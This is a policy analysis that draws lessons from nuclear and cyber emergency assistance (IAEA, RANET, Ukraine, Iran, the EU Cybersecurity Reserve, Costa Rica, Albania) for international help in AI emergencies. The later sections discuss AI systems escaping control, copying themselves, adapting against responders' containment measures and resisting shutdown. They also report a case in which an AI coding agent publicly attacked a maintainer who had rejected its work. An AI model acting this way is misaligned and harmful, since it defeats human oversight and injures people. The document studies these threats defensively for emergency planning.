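In September 2011 the IAEA's General Conference endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. The plan called for fuller use of RANET and for stronger assistance arrangements so that help would arrive promptly. It invited states to consider setting up rapid response teams that they could also send abroad. The IAEA was to carry out fact-finding missions in future emergencies and publish the results, but only with the consent of the state concerned. Governments did not propose a duty to ask for help.

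The plan made the IAEA responsible for giving governments and the public an analysis of an emergency's likely consequences and a forecast of how it might develop, without waiting for a request. The IAEA later concluded that it could use RANET for this work. Experts in other countries can therefore help assess an accident even if the affected government hasn't asked for help, although they will have less data. This would be worth copying for AI. If a model has escaped control in one country, an AI security institute elsewhere that has access to the same model could start studying it without being invited.

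### Ukraine's request

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The same day, Ukraine's nuclear regulator told the IAEA's emergency centre about martial law and an alert at Chernobyl, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022). The regulator was acting as Ukraine's competent authority under the notification treaty, and the centre then stayed in regular contact with Ukrainian officials. Russian troops remained at the Chernobyl site until 31 March. During that time the site lost its monitoring systems and, for a while, its power, and staff couldn't change shifts normally, according to a presentation by the IAEA's Anna Bradford (2022).

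In April, Ukraine sent the agency a detailed list of the equipment it needed, using the secure website where governments exchange emergency information. Interfax's *Ukraine provides IAEA with list of equipment to ensure safe operation* reports that the request went to the IAEA and 31 of its member states, with coordination through RANET. The request included radiation detectors, protective clothing, power supplies, diesel generators and help with computers.

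Twelve RANET members offered equipment. The first shipment came from Australia and France and contained more than 160 dosimeters and monitors, along with hundreds of protective suits, masks, gloves and similar items, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine and IAEA welcome donations from Australia and France*. These items are useful, but they are also the easiest on the list for a government to spare, while few states keep a large diesel generator they can give away.

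The IAEA therefore also began using money from governments to buy equipment for Ukraine, delivering each item when the supplier had it ready. Donors don't need to own the equipment Ukraine lacks, but Ukraine may have to wait for a manufacturer. That delay is tolerable in a long war but would make the arrangement useless in an emergency lasting two days.

By July 2025 the IAEA had coordinated shipments worth more than €19 million. By early December the total was 188 deliveries worth more than €21 million, an average of a little over €110,000 each. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, put the total at €25 million of equipment and €3 million of medical supplies, according to the Lokmat Times. These totals don't separate what RANET members gave from what the agency bought, so they don't show how much the network supplied.

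The work also expanded beyond the original list. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) describes a programme that includes medical care for plant staff, the protection of radioactive sources, and help with the aftermath of the Kakhovka dam's destruction. In 2024 the agency began paying more attention to the electricity grid, because damage to substations can threaten the nuclear plants that depend on them. Ukraine's regulator had kept working, the government knew what it needed, and many states wanted to help. Under those conditions, an arrangement that depends on requests could support a country for years.

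### Staff who stay

The most unusual part of the help is that IAEA staff live at the plants. They have been at Zaporizhzhya since September 2022 and at Ukraine's four other nuclear sites since January 2023. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), the agency had sent 217 missions by 29 August 2025, made up of 176 people who had spent a total of 474 person-months in the country. Half of them had gone more than once, and some had joined over 12 missions. (The 26 field missions that the agency counts for its emergency centre's first 20 years evidently leave these out.)

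A short mission like the one to Monrovia can finish its task, but at a nuclear plant in a war zone the danger changes from day to day and no single repair ends it. IAEA staff therefore stay, up to 14 at a time across the five sites. They talk to managers, walk through the buildings and check conditions against seven requirements that Grossi set out in March 2022, including undamaged reactors, a secure power supply from outside and reliable communication with the regulator.

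The IAEA teams at Ukraine's nuclear plants also act as witnesses. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of endangering the plants, and other governments have few neutral sources of information about conditions there. A team that already knows a site can also take in extra specialists quickly. After a drone damaged the huge shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor, Ukraine's regulator asked for a full safety assessment, and the agency sent extra staff to join its team there, according to the IAEA's *Update 330*.

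The IAEA's fourteen people can't run a plant or stop a drone, and the agency says only that they help reduce the risk of an accident. Ukraine has not had a major radioactive release during the war, but nobody can tell how much of that is due to their presence.

### When another army holds the plant

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhya plant, the largest in Europe, in the first weeks of the invasion. A state that requests assistance has the right to direct it within its own territory, and the plant is still legally on Ukrainian territory. The UN General Assembly declared in October 2022 that Russia's attempted annexation of the region had no validity, and the IAEA follows that resolution. Ukraine therefore keeps the right to direct any assistance at the plant, but it can't give responders access.

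In practice, Russia decides which parts of the plant the IAEA's staff can see. The IAEA reported in 2025 that restrictions on access and information were limiting its ability to assess the plant's safety, and that military activity had delayed the rotation of its teams. In May 2026, for example, Russian representatives told the team that a drone carrying explosives had fallen near a turbine hall without detonating, but the team couldn't confirm it, according to the environmental organisation Bellona (2026).

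The IAEA effectively needs legal consent from Ukraine and practical consent from Russia, so it has worked with both governments while recognising only Ukraine as the plant's rightful owner. In September 2024 its General Conference called on Russia to give the team unrestricted access until it returned the plant to Ukraine. In June 2025 Grossi met Ukraine's president in Kyiv and, three days later, the head of Russia's state nuclear company in Kaliningrad, where they discussed how to rotate the team safely.

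The same is true of repairs. The Zaporizhzhya plant generates no electricity, but it needs outside power to keep its fuel cool, and in July 2025 it lost that power completely for the ninth time in the war. After another such loss in November 2026, the agency was trying to arrange a local ceasefire with both states for repairs, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). The agency's "good offices", which look like a minor function in the Assistance Convention, may matter more at Zaporizhzhya than any equipment it could send.

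The treaty has no rules for territory that one state owns and another controls. A data centre in an occupied or breakaway region would raise the same problem. The government with the right to invite foreign experts couldn't let them in, and whoever controlled the building would have no recognised authority to invite them.

### Iran, March 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. On 2 March Grossi told the IAEA's Board that the emergency centre had been trying to contact Iran's nuclear regulator, "with no response so far". He called the link an "indispensable channel of communication" (IAEA, 2026).

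The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026) reported that Grossi told reporters later that day that the agency had some contact with other Iranian officials, though it was "very limited". In his speech to the Board, Grossi had said there was no indication of damage to any Iranian nuclear site. Moments after the speech, Iran's ambassador to the agency told journalists outside the room that the Natanz enrichment complex had been attacked the day before. The next morning the IAEA confirmed from new satellite images that entrance buildings at Natanz were damaged, according to World Nuclear News.

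No one has reported any harm from the delay. Radiation in neighbouring countries stayed normal, and the IAEA expected no radiological consequences from the damage at Natanz. But if a strike had hit the working reactor at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, neighbouring governments would have needed to know within hours whether to move people. Iran's regulator was the body most likely to know.

By 18 March Iran was reporting incidents to the IAEA again. It told the agency that a projectile had hit the Bushehr site, and the IAEA confirmed that a structure 350 metres from the reactor had been destroyed, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. More reports followed, including one on 4 April that a fragment had killed a worker at the site. The IAEA attributed these reports to "Iran" and not to the regulator, so they don't establish when, or whether,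 the regulator resumed direct contact with the IAEA. A notice from the Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS (2026), still described the IAEA as unable to make direct contact on 16 March, but it repeated Grossi's statement from two weeks earlier.

In September Iran told the Board that its regulatory system had "continued to function effectively" during the attacks (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026). This may well be true, and it is compatible with what Grossi said. Iran's inspectors could have kept supervising reactors while their connection to Vienna was down, or while they were under orders not to reply.

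Grossi said the conflict was limiting communications, which supports the first explanation. Iran was also angry with the agency. In an April letter, its foreign minister blamed the attacks partly on inaction by the UN and the IAEA. But anger can't be the whole explanation, because the IAEA reported receiving information from the regulator during the attacks of June 2025.

Another attack in the region shows how the system works when the affected state and the agency stay in contact. On 17 May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant had to run emergency diesel generators. Grossi told the Security Council that the agency was in close contact with senior Emirati officials, according to the United Nations.

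A contact point is useful only while someone answers. The IAEA had other ways to learn what was happening in Iran. It watched radiation monitors in neighbouring countries, and in April it used satellite images and its knowledge of the site to confirm a strike 75 metres from Bushehr's perimeter, as Reuters (2026) reported. But this information could not replace a government's request for help. By June the agency had experts on standby to travel to the region, and they would still have needed an invitation.

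In an AI emergency, other governments would have fewer substitutes for information from the affected state. Satellites cannot show which AI system is running inside a building, and instruments across the border cannot detect whether it has escaped. An AI system that was attacking networks could also cut off the officials other governments were trying to reach.

### May a government refuse to ask?

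The Assistance Convention allows this, but it is less certain whether general international law does too. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law, took up the question for disasters of every kind. In 2016 it completed 18 draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters. They aren't a treaty and don't bind states by themselves, although some may reflect duties that states already have.

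Article 11 is the main departure from the nuclear treaty. An affected state has a duty to seek help from other states, the UN or other suitable helpers if a disaster "manifestly exceeds its national response capacity". The state still chooses whom to approach. The Commission wrote "seek" instead of "request" because it had in mind a negotiation in which the government explores what help is available before agreeing to any.

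Under Article 13, foreign help requires the affected state's consent, but the state must not withhold consent "arbitrarily" and must answer offers in good time whenever possible. According to the Commission's commentary, a refusal isn't arbitrary if the state is able and willing to cope alone, or if it has already accepted suitable help from someone else. A refusal is much harder to justify when people need help they can't get in any other way. Under Article 10, the affected state keeps the primary role in directing the help, as it does under the nuclear treaty.

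Some governments objected that these duties had no basis in existing law and intruded on sovereignty. Others, including the United States for years, preferred practical guidance to a treaty. Critics also feared that a powerful state could call a refusal of help arbitrary and use it as a pretext for intervention. Nothing in the articles allows anyone to enter a state without its consent, but governments that have experienced intervention may not find this very reassuring.

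There are two more serious objections. The articles don't appoint anyone to decide whether a disaster has exceeded a state's capacity, so the decision will usually fall to a government that would rather not ask for help. The word "manifestly" helps only in the clearest cases. The duties are also one-sided. An overwhelmed state must seek help, but the states it approaches only have to consider the request and reply quickly, so a government could publicly admit that it can't cope and still receive no help.

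In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided that states should negotiate a binding treaty based on the draft articles and conclude it by the end of 2027. Articles 11 and 13 remain proposals until states adopt a text, and governments can still weaken or remove the duty in either article.

Even if those articles survive unchanged, they would probably have made no difference in Japan, Ukraine or Iran. Japan did seek help, and the draft doesn't require a state to use any particular treaty. Ukraine asked for help without being obliged to. Iran had no radiation disaster, so its capacity to respond was not exceeded. Under Article 18, the draft also does not apply where the law of armed conflict governs the response, which limits its effect in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The new duties are aimed at governments that are at peace and plainly overwhelmed but unwilling to say so.

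They would fit AI emergencies badly. First, Article 3 defines a disaster as an event that has already resulted in widespread death, suffering, displacement or damage serious enough to disrupt society. An AI system that is copying itself to new machines may not have done any of that yet, and by the time it has, outside help may be too late. Second, the duty to seek help falls on the state where the disaster takes place. If a system in one country's data centre shuts down hospitals in another, only the country with the hospitals has to seek help.

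### What an agreement could change

A better agreement could do most for a government that wants help but can't organise it. Japan had trouble in 2011 partly because a register lacked a category it needed and partly because it lacked an official at home, and states can fix both problems in advance. A government can ask its allies directly without causing a problem, as long as it tells other states what help it is getting and what it has learned.

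An agreement could also prepare for cases where a state can't be reached. A state could name a second contact outside the country, such as an ambassador, and give that person the power to request help. Iran's ambassador in Vienna was able to speak to journalists when the regulator in Tehran couldn't be reached. A state could go further and consent in advance to limited help from abroad if nobody answers for a set number of hours. Most governments wouldn't let that consent apply during a war, when an enemy might exploit it, but they might accept it for a network failure or a natural disaster.

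Divided control of a site is harder to prepare for. Governments can agree beforehand on a neutral body that both sides would allow in, and Zaporizhzhya shows that this has some value, but they can't force an occupying army to give that body access.

An arrangement that depends on a request for help can't work when a government knows it has a dangerous problem and doesn't want outsiders to see it. Requiring the government to answer offers by a deadline and give reasons would make a refusal more visible and perhaps more embarrassing. Other states could analyse the danger from outside and protect their own people. To send anyone in without the government's consent, they would need a Security Council mandate, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

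## Emergency teams for cyberattacks as an existing digital version

When hackers shut down a ministry or a hospital, the government often needs outsiders who can find the intruders, get them out and restore the systems. A cyberattack resembles an AI emergency more closely than a lost radioactive source does. The danger can cross borders in seconds, helpers can do much of the work from another continent, and many of the best helpers work for companies.

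No worldwide treaty like the Assistance Convention covers help with cyberattacks. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed a voluntary norm that states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. In 2024 the UN opened a directory of national contact points. Beyond that, a state depends on its neighbours, its allies and the companies it can hire.

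### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The most developed arrangement is probably the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, through which the EU buys experts' time in advance from private security firms. The *Cyber Solidarity Act* (Regulation (EU) 2025/38) sets out the rules.

Only public authorities can ask the Reserve for help. In a member state these are the cyber crisis authority and the national computer security incident response teams, and a central EU team asks on behalf of EU institutions. A national authority can apply on behalf of a hospital, because health is one of the critical sectors that the Reserve serves.

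The incident must be at least "significant". A separate EU directive defines a significant incident as one that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation affected, or considerable damage to others. A government can therefore ask for help before the damage has happened, which the UN's draft articles on disasters would not allow. This would be a good threshold for AI emergencies too.

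The authority must also have taken "all appropriate measures" to limit the damage, and its request must describe them. It has to estimate what help it needs and assess the risk of the incident spreading to other member states. The nuclear treaty requires much less. The extra conditions make sense when 27 countries share a small budget, but a government that doesn't yet understand what has happened may struggle to complete the request.

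The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, assesses requests from member states and must answer within 48 hours. This improves on the nuclear treaty's "promptly", but the deadline applies only to the reply. For the help itself, the Act requires only that firms can deliver their services "within a short timeframe". A fast-moving attack could do most of its harm before ENISA replied.

ENISA's contracts matter more than its deadline. ENISA has already hired the firms, so, unlike with a nuclear request, no minister in another country has to agree to help.

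The Act also has a rule for competing requests, which the nuclear treaty lacks. ENISA and the European Commission, the EU's executive, weigh the severity of each incident, the kind of organisation affected, the risk of spread and the steps the requesting government has taken itself. If two requests rank equally, a member state has priority over any other applicant. An AI agreement would need a similar rule.

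### Firms and money

By June 2026 the Reserve had 47 private providers, according to *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). Each had passed a check on whether people or entities in EU member states control it. The Act permits exceptions for firms under foreign control if the necessary expertise might otherwise be unavailable and the security risk is proportionate. For AI, that exception could easily become the norm in Europe, since most companies that build the leading models are American or Chinese.

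Firms must show that they have done similar work for public authorities or critical industries, and their staff need security clearance where a member state requires it. The firms will also need certification once the EU has a scheme for such services. ENISA began drafting the scheme in 2025, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). RANET has no compulsory outside check of this kind.

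Keeping experts available for emergencies that may not happen is expensive, so the Reserve converts unused expert days into preparedness work (ENISA, *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). If a country has few incidents in a year, the firm can run exercises or training there. The responders then get to know some of the networks they might later have to rescue, which is worth almost as much as the money saved.

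The European Commission is giving ENISA €36 million for the Reserve over three years, which is €12 million a year, or roughly €440,000 for each member state. The European Parliament's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) gives an earlier estimate of about €44.5 million, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs. At an assumed rate of €1,500 a day per expert, which is not extravagant, €12 million pays for 8,000 days of work, enough for about 26 teams of ten people working for 30 days each. This should be plenty if incidents come one at a time, but a single attack that crippled every member state would use up the year's money in a month, with one team sent to each.

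The Act also supports help that one member state gives another directly. The EU can cover the costs through a grant, and in justified cases the grant can include money the helper spent before applying. When a third party has a budget for assistance, the states involved don't have to argue about who will pay on the first day of an emergency.

### Countries outside the EU

A country outside the EU can use the Reserve only if it has joined the EU's digital funding programme on terms that include the Reserve. It must also tell the Commission about its cyber defences before it gets help. The Commission then checks that the country is keeping to the agreement and has prepared adequately for incidents, and that helping it is consistent with EU foreign policy. If so, the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, can authorise support for up to a year at a time and can withdraw the authorisation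 at any point.

Moldova was the first non-EU country to get access, as The Record reported. The Council of the European Union authorised this on 14 July 2025 in *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458* (2025). Ukraine followed on 15 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). The Council took four weeks to approve the Commission's 18 May proposal, which is quick for the Council but too slow for a country already under attack.

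Authorised countries also have a weaker guarantee of a quick reply. The Commission, not ENISA, assesses their requests, and it must reply "without undue delay" instead of within 48 hours.

The EU helps Ukraine partly out of self-interest. The European Commission's *authorising support from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve to Ukraine* (2026) argues that cyberattacks often spread, so neighbours with stronger cyber defences protect the EU's own market and industry. This seems a good reason for the EU to pay for the support.

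The IAEA sent specialists to Liberia even though Liberia had not joined the nuclear treaty. ENISA couldn't do the same, because the Act allows support to a non-EU country only while a Council authorisation is in force. A poor country far from Europe, with no agreement with the EU and no strategic importance to it, can't get help from the Reserve.

### Has anyone used the Reserve?

As of late 2026, there seems to be no public account of the Reserve's firms responding to a specific emergency. ENISA's management board praised the "significant number of services delivered in 2025", but the phrase doesn't distinguish emergency response from training. Some of those services may also belong to an older support programme, which ENISA was moving over from that year. The European Commission's *authorising support from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for Moldova* (2026), a proposal to renew the country's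 access from July 2026, notes that Moldova has been eligible for a year but doesn't mention any occasion when it received help.

The lack of public reports isn't good evidence that nobody has asked for help. Victims of cyberattacks often prefer to keep quiet. A user must report on the help and its lessons within two months, but the report goes to the Commission, ENISA and networks of national authorities, and nobody has to publish it. For now, the case for the Reserve rests on its design, but the Commission must evaluate the Act by 5 February 2027, and that evaluation should give a better idea of how much the Reserve has done.

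### The Cyber Rapid Response Teams

The Cyber Rapid Response Teams, a smaller Lithuanian-led project within the EU's framework for defence cooperation, are more like RANET. They consist of government experts whom member states lend for a mission.

On 22 February 2022, at Ukraine's request, Lithuania announced that it was activating a team of eight to twelve experts from Croatia, Estonia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania. They were to help Ukrainian institutions detect and deal with cyberattacks, remotely and on site. Russia invaded two days later, and the team never went to Ukraine. It could still advise remotely, but there is little public evidence of what that achieved.

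An American military team did better, mainly because it had started earlier. It arrived in December 2021, searched Ukrainian networks alongside local staff, and left shortly before the invasion. According to US Cyber Command, the team then continued to help remotely with analysis and advice. By that time it knew the networks and the people who ran them, which the European team would have had to learn during the invasion.

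About a week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament also changed a law that had kept government data on servers inside the country. Ministries could then move their data to foreign companies' data centres, out of reach of Russian missiles. Under the old law, the companies' offers of help would have been much less useful.

The response teams later went to Moldova at the request of its government IT and cybersecurity service. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence, experts from eight member states worked in Chisinau around the presidential election and EU referendum of October 2024. They first got to know the systems and then looked for weaknesses with Moldovan staff. The election date had been known for months, so the mission is little evidence of how fast a team could form after a surprise attack.

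### Costa Rica, 2022

In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry, encrypted its files and demanded $10 million, which it later raised to $20 million. The government refused to pay. The ministry had to shut down its tax and customs systems, so importers went back to paper forms and goods piled up at the ports. The attackers also targeted more than two dozen other public bodies. On 8 May, his first day in office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency.

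Costa Rica asked friendly governments and companies for help, and officials named the United States, Israel, Spain and Microsoft among those that helped in the first weeks. The best-documented contribution was a Spanish government tool that stops ransomware from running on a computer. Costa Rican staff could install it on thousands of machines without waiting for a foreign team. The legal terms of this help don't seem to be public.

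The crisis continued despite the help. On 31 May, six weeks after the first attack, another criminal group hit the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The fund switched off its digital medical records, and thousands of patients missed appointments. The finance ministry was still restoring its systems at the time. Six weeks is too short for foreign experts to secure a whole government, though they can clean a single network fairly quickly.

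### Albania, 2022

On 15 July 2022 Albania's government had to take its websites and online services offline after an attack that encrypted and wiped data. The shutdown was more disruptive because the government had recently closed many of its public counters and moved the services online. American investigators later found that the attackers had been inside the network for about 14 months.

Soon after the attack, Albania hired Microsoft's incident response team to lead the investigation, and the FBI also helped. In early September, the White House said American officials had been in Albania for weeks. Microsoft judged that the attempt to destroy data had mostly failed, with a success rate below 10%.

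The investigators blamed Iran. On 7 September, 54 days after the attack, Albania broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. The United States backed the accusation and imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry two days later. Another attack disrupted Albania's border control system the same week. An American military team then spent about three months searching Albanian networks for other intrusions.

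### Remote work and access to networks

External based support can make up most of the response to a cyberattack, because a specialist in another country can examine malicious software and send back a tool. But remote help requires a working connection and someone on site whom the helper can trust, and an attack may have removed both.

Access is a harder problem in a cyberattack than in a radiation emergency. A team measuring radiation learns little about a country except where it is contaminated, but a team searching a finance ministry's network may be able to read every citizen's tax return. If its members work for a foreign military, they might be tempted to read more than they need to. The "unfettered access" in the IAEA's instructions for an Assistance Action Plan would alarm most governments if it meant giving a foreign team administrator passwords.

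Governments deal with this mainly by choosing whom to trust. The EU checks who owns the firms. Ukraine and Albania let in an ally's military, with local staff working beside it. A host can also keep a record of every command, or let the visitors see everything but have its own staff make the changes. These precautions take time, so a government should decide on them before an attack. They would matter even more if the helpers needed access to an advanced AI model, because anyone who can copy the model can take it home.

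Private responders can also have a conflict of interest, as Albania's experience shows. The attackers got in through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, on a server where nobody had installed a fix that had been available for about two years. Microsoft was therefore investigating a break-in that involved its own product. It knew the software better than anyone, and there is no sign that it hid anything, but it had a commercial interest in how people understood the cause. The same conflict would arise if a government asked an AI company why the company's model had gone wrong. The government would need the company's engineers and, ideally, someone independent to check what they reported.

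### Immunity and damage

The Cyber Solidarity Act does not give helpers immunity from arrest or lawsuits, or make the requesting state cover the damage they cause. The firm providing help signs an agreement with the authority that asked for it, and sometimes with the affected organisation too. This agreement must include terms on liability, and ENISA writes templates for it.

Suppose a contractor cleaning up a hospital's network deletes a database that a private laboratory also relies on. Under the nuclear rules, the requesting state would handle the laboratory's claim and pay any valid damages. Under the Act, the Commission, ENISA and the authority that requested the help have no contractual liability to the laboratory, which would probably have to seek compensation from the firm or the hospital. This puts more of the risk on the helper. That is reasonable for a firm that charges for its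 work and can buy insurance, but a government lending its experts for free might not accept it.

Military helpers may have other protection. Albania belongs to NATO, whose treaty on visiting forces gives the sending state the first right to prosecute its personnel for acts committed on duty. When only the sending state is responsible for damage to third parties, it normally pays 75% of the compensation and the host pays 25%. That split might be a useful compromise for states that have opted out of the nuclear treaty's rules on claims.

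No foreign responder seems to have been arrested or sued over the work in Costa Rica or Albania, so the lack of an immunity treaty caused no visible trouble there. But two cases can't rule out trouble in others, or show whether the legal risk deterred other governments from helping.

Responders to a cyberattack face a legal risk specific to computers, because an attacker's trail often leads to a machine in a third country and breaking into a system is a crime almost everywhere. The host country can authorise responders to search its own networks but not that machine, and any immunity it granted them wouldn't apply there. A team chasing copies of an AI system would face the same problem almost at once.

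### Naming the attacker

Most radiation emergencies are accidents, so the clean-up can begin without anyone accusing a foreign government. Cyber emergencies are usually deliberate, and the evidence responders use to remove the intruder also helps identify who was behind the attack. This helped Albania because American support made its accusation more credible. A more cautious government might fear that accepting American help would commit it to the American conclusion about who was responsible.

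The Act doesn't require a government to say who attacked it when it requests help from the Reserve, so help needn't wait until the attacker is identified. An AI agreement should copy this, because in the first hours it may be unclear whether a person is misusing the system or has lost control of it.

Politics still affects which non-EU countries the Reserve helps. In its proposals for Moldova and Ukraine, the Commission openly blames Russia for attacks on both countries. That may be justified, but it means the Reserve couldn't do what the IAEA does at Zaporizhzhya, where IAEA staff need the cooperation of both sides. No cyber response body seems to have the IAEA's standing with rival powers.

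### Who would answer a country without allies?

Cyber assistance most clearly lacks two of the nuclear provisions, the duty to answer a request and the IAEA's duty to pass one on. The UN's norm is voluntary, and its directory gives governments telephone numbers but makes nobody responsible for finding them a team. Costa Rica and Albania managed without either duty. But Costa Rica had good relations with the United States, and Albania was a NATO ally, so their cases show little about what happens to a country with neither advantage. Such a country could hire a firm if it had the money and the firm had people free. During an attack on many countries at once, it would be bidding against richer governments and large companies for the same few specialists.

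## Who could help a state with an AI emergency

A government without powerful allies can't get far in an AI emergency by asking for help in general. It has to work out what it needs and who can provide it. For radiation, the IAEA's request form offers eight kinds of help to choose from. Governments have no agreed list for AI, but one would probably include at least these five tasks:

| Task | What experts abroad could do | What needs someone on site |
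|---|---|---|
| Confirming that an AI system is the cause | Most of the analysis, using logs and network records | Collecting the logs if the network is down |
| Finding where the system runs | Tracing accounts and connections | Matching those records to machines in the building |
| Preserving evidence | Copying files over a connection they trust | Copying data from machines that are offline |
| Advising on isolation or shutdown | Almost all of the advice | Unplugging machines, cutting power and checking that it worked |
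| Restoring services | Sending tools and clean software | Rebuilding machines, and running services by hand until they work |

### What the helpers would do

Confirming the cause may be the hardest task. The legal scholar Jon Truby, in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, expects the first signs to look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and AI's role to become clear later or never. In Goiânia, a physicist with a borrowed radiation meter could confirm in a morning that radiation was the cause. No instrument can do that for AI, so analysts would have to compare the victim's logs with what they know about how AI agents behave, and ask AI companies whether their records match.

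A government should therefore be able to request a diagnosis even if it only suspects that AI is involved. If it is wrong, the helpers lose a few hours and the government learns that it has a different problem. Truby similarly wants the international definition of an AI emergency to cover suspected cases, so that governments can act before they have proof.

Helpers need records from different organisations to find the system. A cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, knows which customer is using which machines but often not what the customer is running on them. An AI company knows which accounts use its own service. Neither record helps much if someone is using their own hardware to run an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download. Sometimes nobody knows whose system it is. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026)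 describes an AI coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the underlying model.

Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the harm. Cutting the power erases a computer's working memory, which may be the best record of what the system was doing. Copying the memory first takes time, during which the system may keep running. Helpers can explain how much evidence a quick shutdown would destroy, but the government has to decide whether to wait.

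The most detailed guidance on shutting down an AI system covers the worst cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which cuts a system off from what it needs to operate, such as computers, networks and electricity, from neutralisation, which removes the threat itself, for example by finding and deleting remaining copies. If a government reconnects everything after containment alone, the threat returns.

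The framework also separates accidents from cases in which an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accident, such as trading systems driving each other out of control, breaking the connection between the systems should end the problem, so automatic circuit breakers are suitable. A hostile system may adapt to each measure, so responders need a planned series of increasingly strong ones. A team that mistook a hostile system for an accident might declare the emergency over too early.

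Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. The second class includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. The most drastic include shutting down the power supply and accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. A foreign expert can recommend measures in the first class on technical grounds, but the others are mainly political decisions. Shutting off the power, for example, may kill people on life support, and no government should let a visiting analyst make that choice.

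Restoring services looks much like recovery from a cyberattack, and many of the same people could do it. The main difference is that they would first need to stop any copies of the AI system that are still active, because otherwise those copies may attack a hospital's network once it is rebuilt.

This would rarely require a large foreign team. The requesting state needs a few people on site whom it trusts and who can follow technical instructions, plus a larger group of specialists abroad. A state without such people on site would need some to come from abroad, much as Liberia did in 2024.

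### Who has the skills and the access

Few organisations have both the skills to investigate an AI system and access to it. The companies that build the models do, at least for their own products. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a report from the British think tank Chatham House, concludes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do, how they behave and how they fail. An AI company can also suspend a customer's account or withdraw a model from its service within minutes, which no foreign government can do.

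Cloud providers have access to the machines but may know little about the models running on them. They can disconnect a customer remotely and preserve a copy of its disks. In the data centre example, the foreign company that owns the building might therefore be more useful in the first hour than any government.

Among public bodies, AI security institutes come closest to having the expertise to help. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists institutes or equivalent bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, among others. The British institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. Testing a model in a laboratory with the developer's cooperation is good preparation for diagnosing one that is attacking a bank, but the work is different. The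 institutes' access to models also depends largely on agreements with the companies that develop them.

National cyber agencies, by contrast, know how to search a network, preserve evidence and work long hours with officials in a crisis, but few of their staff are likely to know how an advanced model behaves. An AI emergency team would probably need people from both kinds of organisation.

Independent evaluators such as METR, an American nonprofit, can check what a company reports about its own model. They are small, and they usually need the company to give them access.

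Some cases will go undetected by all of these organisations. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence services and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no signal in any AI developer's systems.

### Why governments can promise less than in a nuclear emergency

Most of the capabilities in RANET belong to states, or to laboratories and hospitals whose help a state can offer. If France registers a team that measures fallout, it can send that team, and the team can take its measurements without permission from the reactor's owner.

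An AI security institute is in a weaker position. It can offer its analysts, but it can't promise account records, internal logs or a copy of a closed model, because those belong to a company. Nuclear power has a milder version of this problem. The firm that designed a reactor knows it best, but engineers in every country with the same type know it too. Perhaps nobody outside the company that built a closed AI model has studied its inner workings in similar depth.

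This gives the company's home government a role that has no close equivalent in the nuclear system. Suppose the small country's data centre is running an American company's model. Japan's institute might answer the request first and do most of the analysis. But if the company refused to hand over its logs, only a government with legal power over it could force it to, and that would usually be the American government. Its most valuable help might be a legal order rather than technical experts. Since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, a request would often end up with the American or Chinese government, whichever institute received it.

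Open-weight models are easier for outside helpers to study because any competent institute can download one without asking permission. However, the company that released the model may be unable to stop the copies, so helpers would lose the quickest way to shut the system down.

### What a register would list

A register of teams that can help with AI emergencies could copy RANET's basic form, with a separate entry for each task a team can perform. RANET entries for reactor advice list the reactor types. AI entries should similarly list the models a team has tested and the access it had, because a team that has only typed questions into a public chatbot knows much less about the model than one that has examined the model itself.

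An entry might list four analysts who can be reached by telephone within an hour and can work remotely for three days. It might say that they have experience with two named models and one cloud platform, and that they can study a system's logs but not restore a hospital network. It should also record the languages they speak, any conditions on their help, and whether their government can legally require a company to release data for another country's emergency. Few governments probably have that power today.

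Companies should have entries too. A government could certify a company's specialists, as the nuclear manual allows, or the company could list a contact who has the authority to suspend a model. Listing a contact would be cheaper and, in many emergencies, more useful.

Testing the entries would be easier than in the nuclear system in one way, because organisers can stage an incident on a closed copy of a network for a team to investigate without endangering anyone. They could run ten cases in which a simulated ministry reports strange activity, four of which involve no AI system. A team that blamed AI every time would get six right, so the organisers should count false alarms separately. They could also measure how long the team took to find the affected machines and check whether it had damaged any evidence. They should make some of the calls at night and without warning.

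These results would go out of date quickly. RANET's review every two years suits a soil laboratory, but an AI team that was excellent two years ago might never have seen the models in use today. It would make sense to test teams again whenever a major new model comes into wide use.
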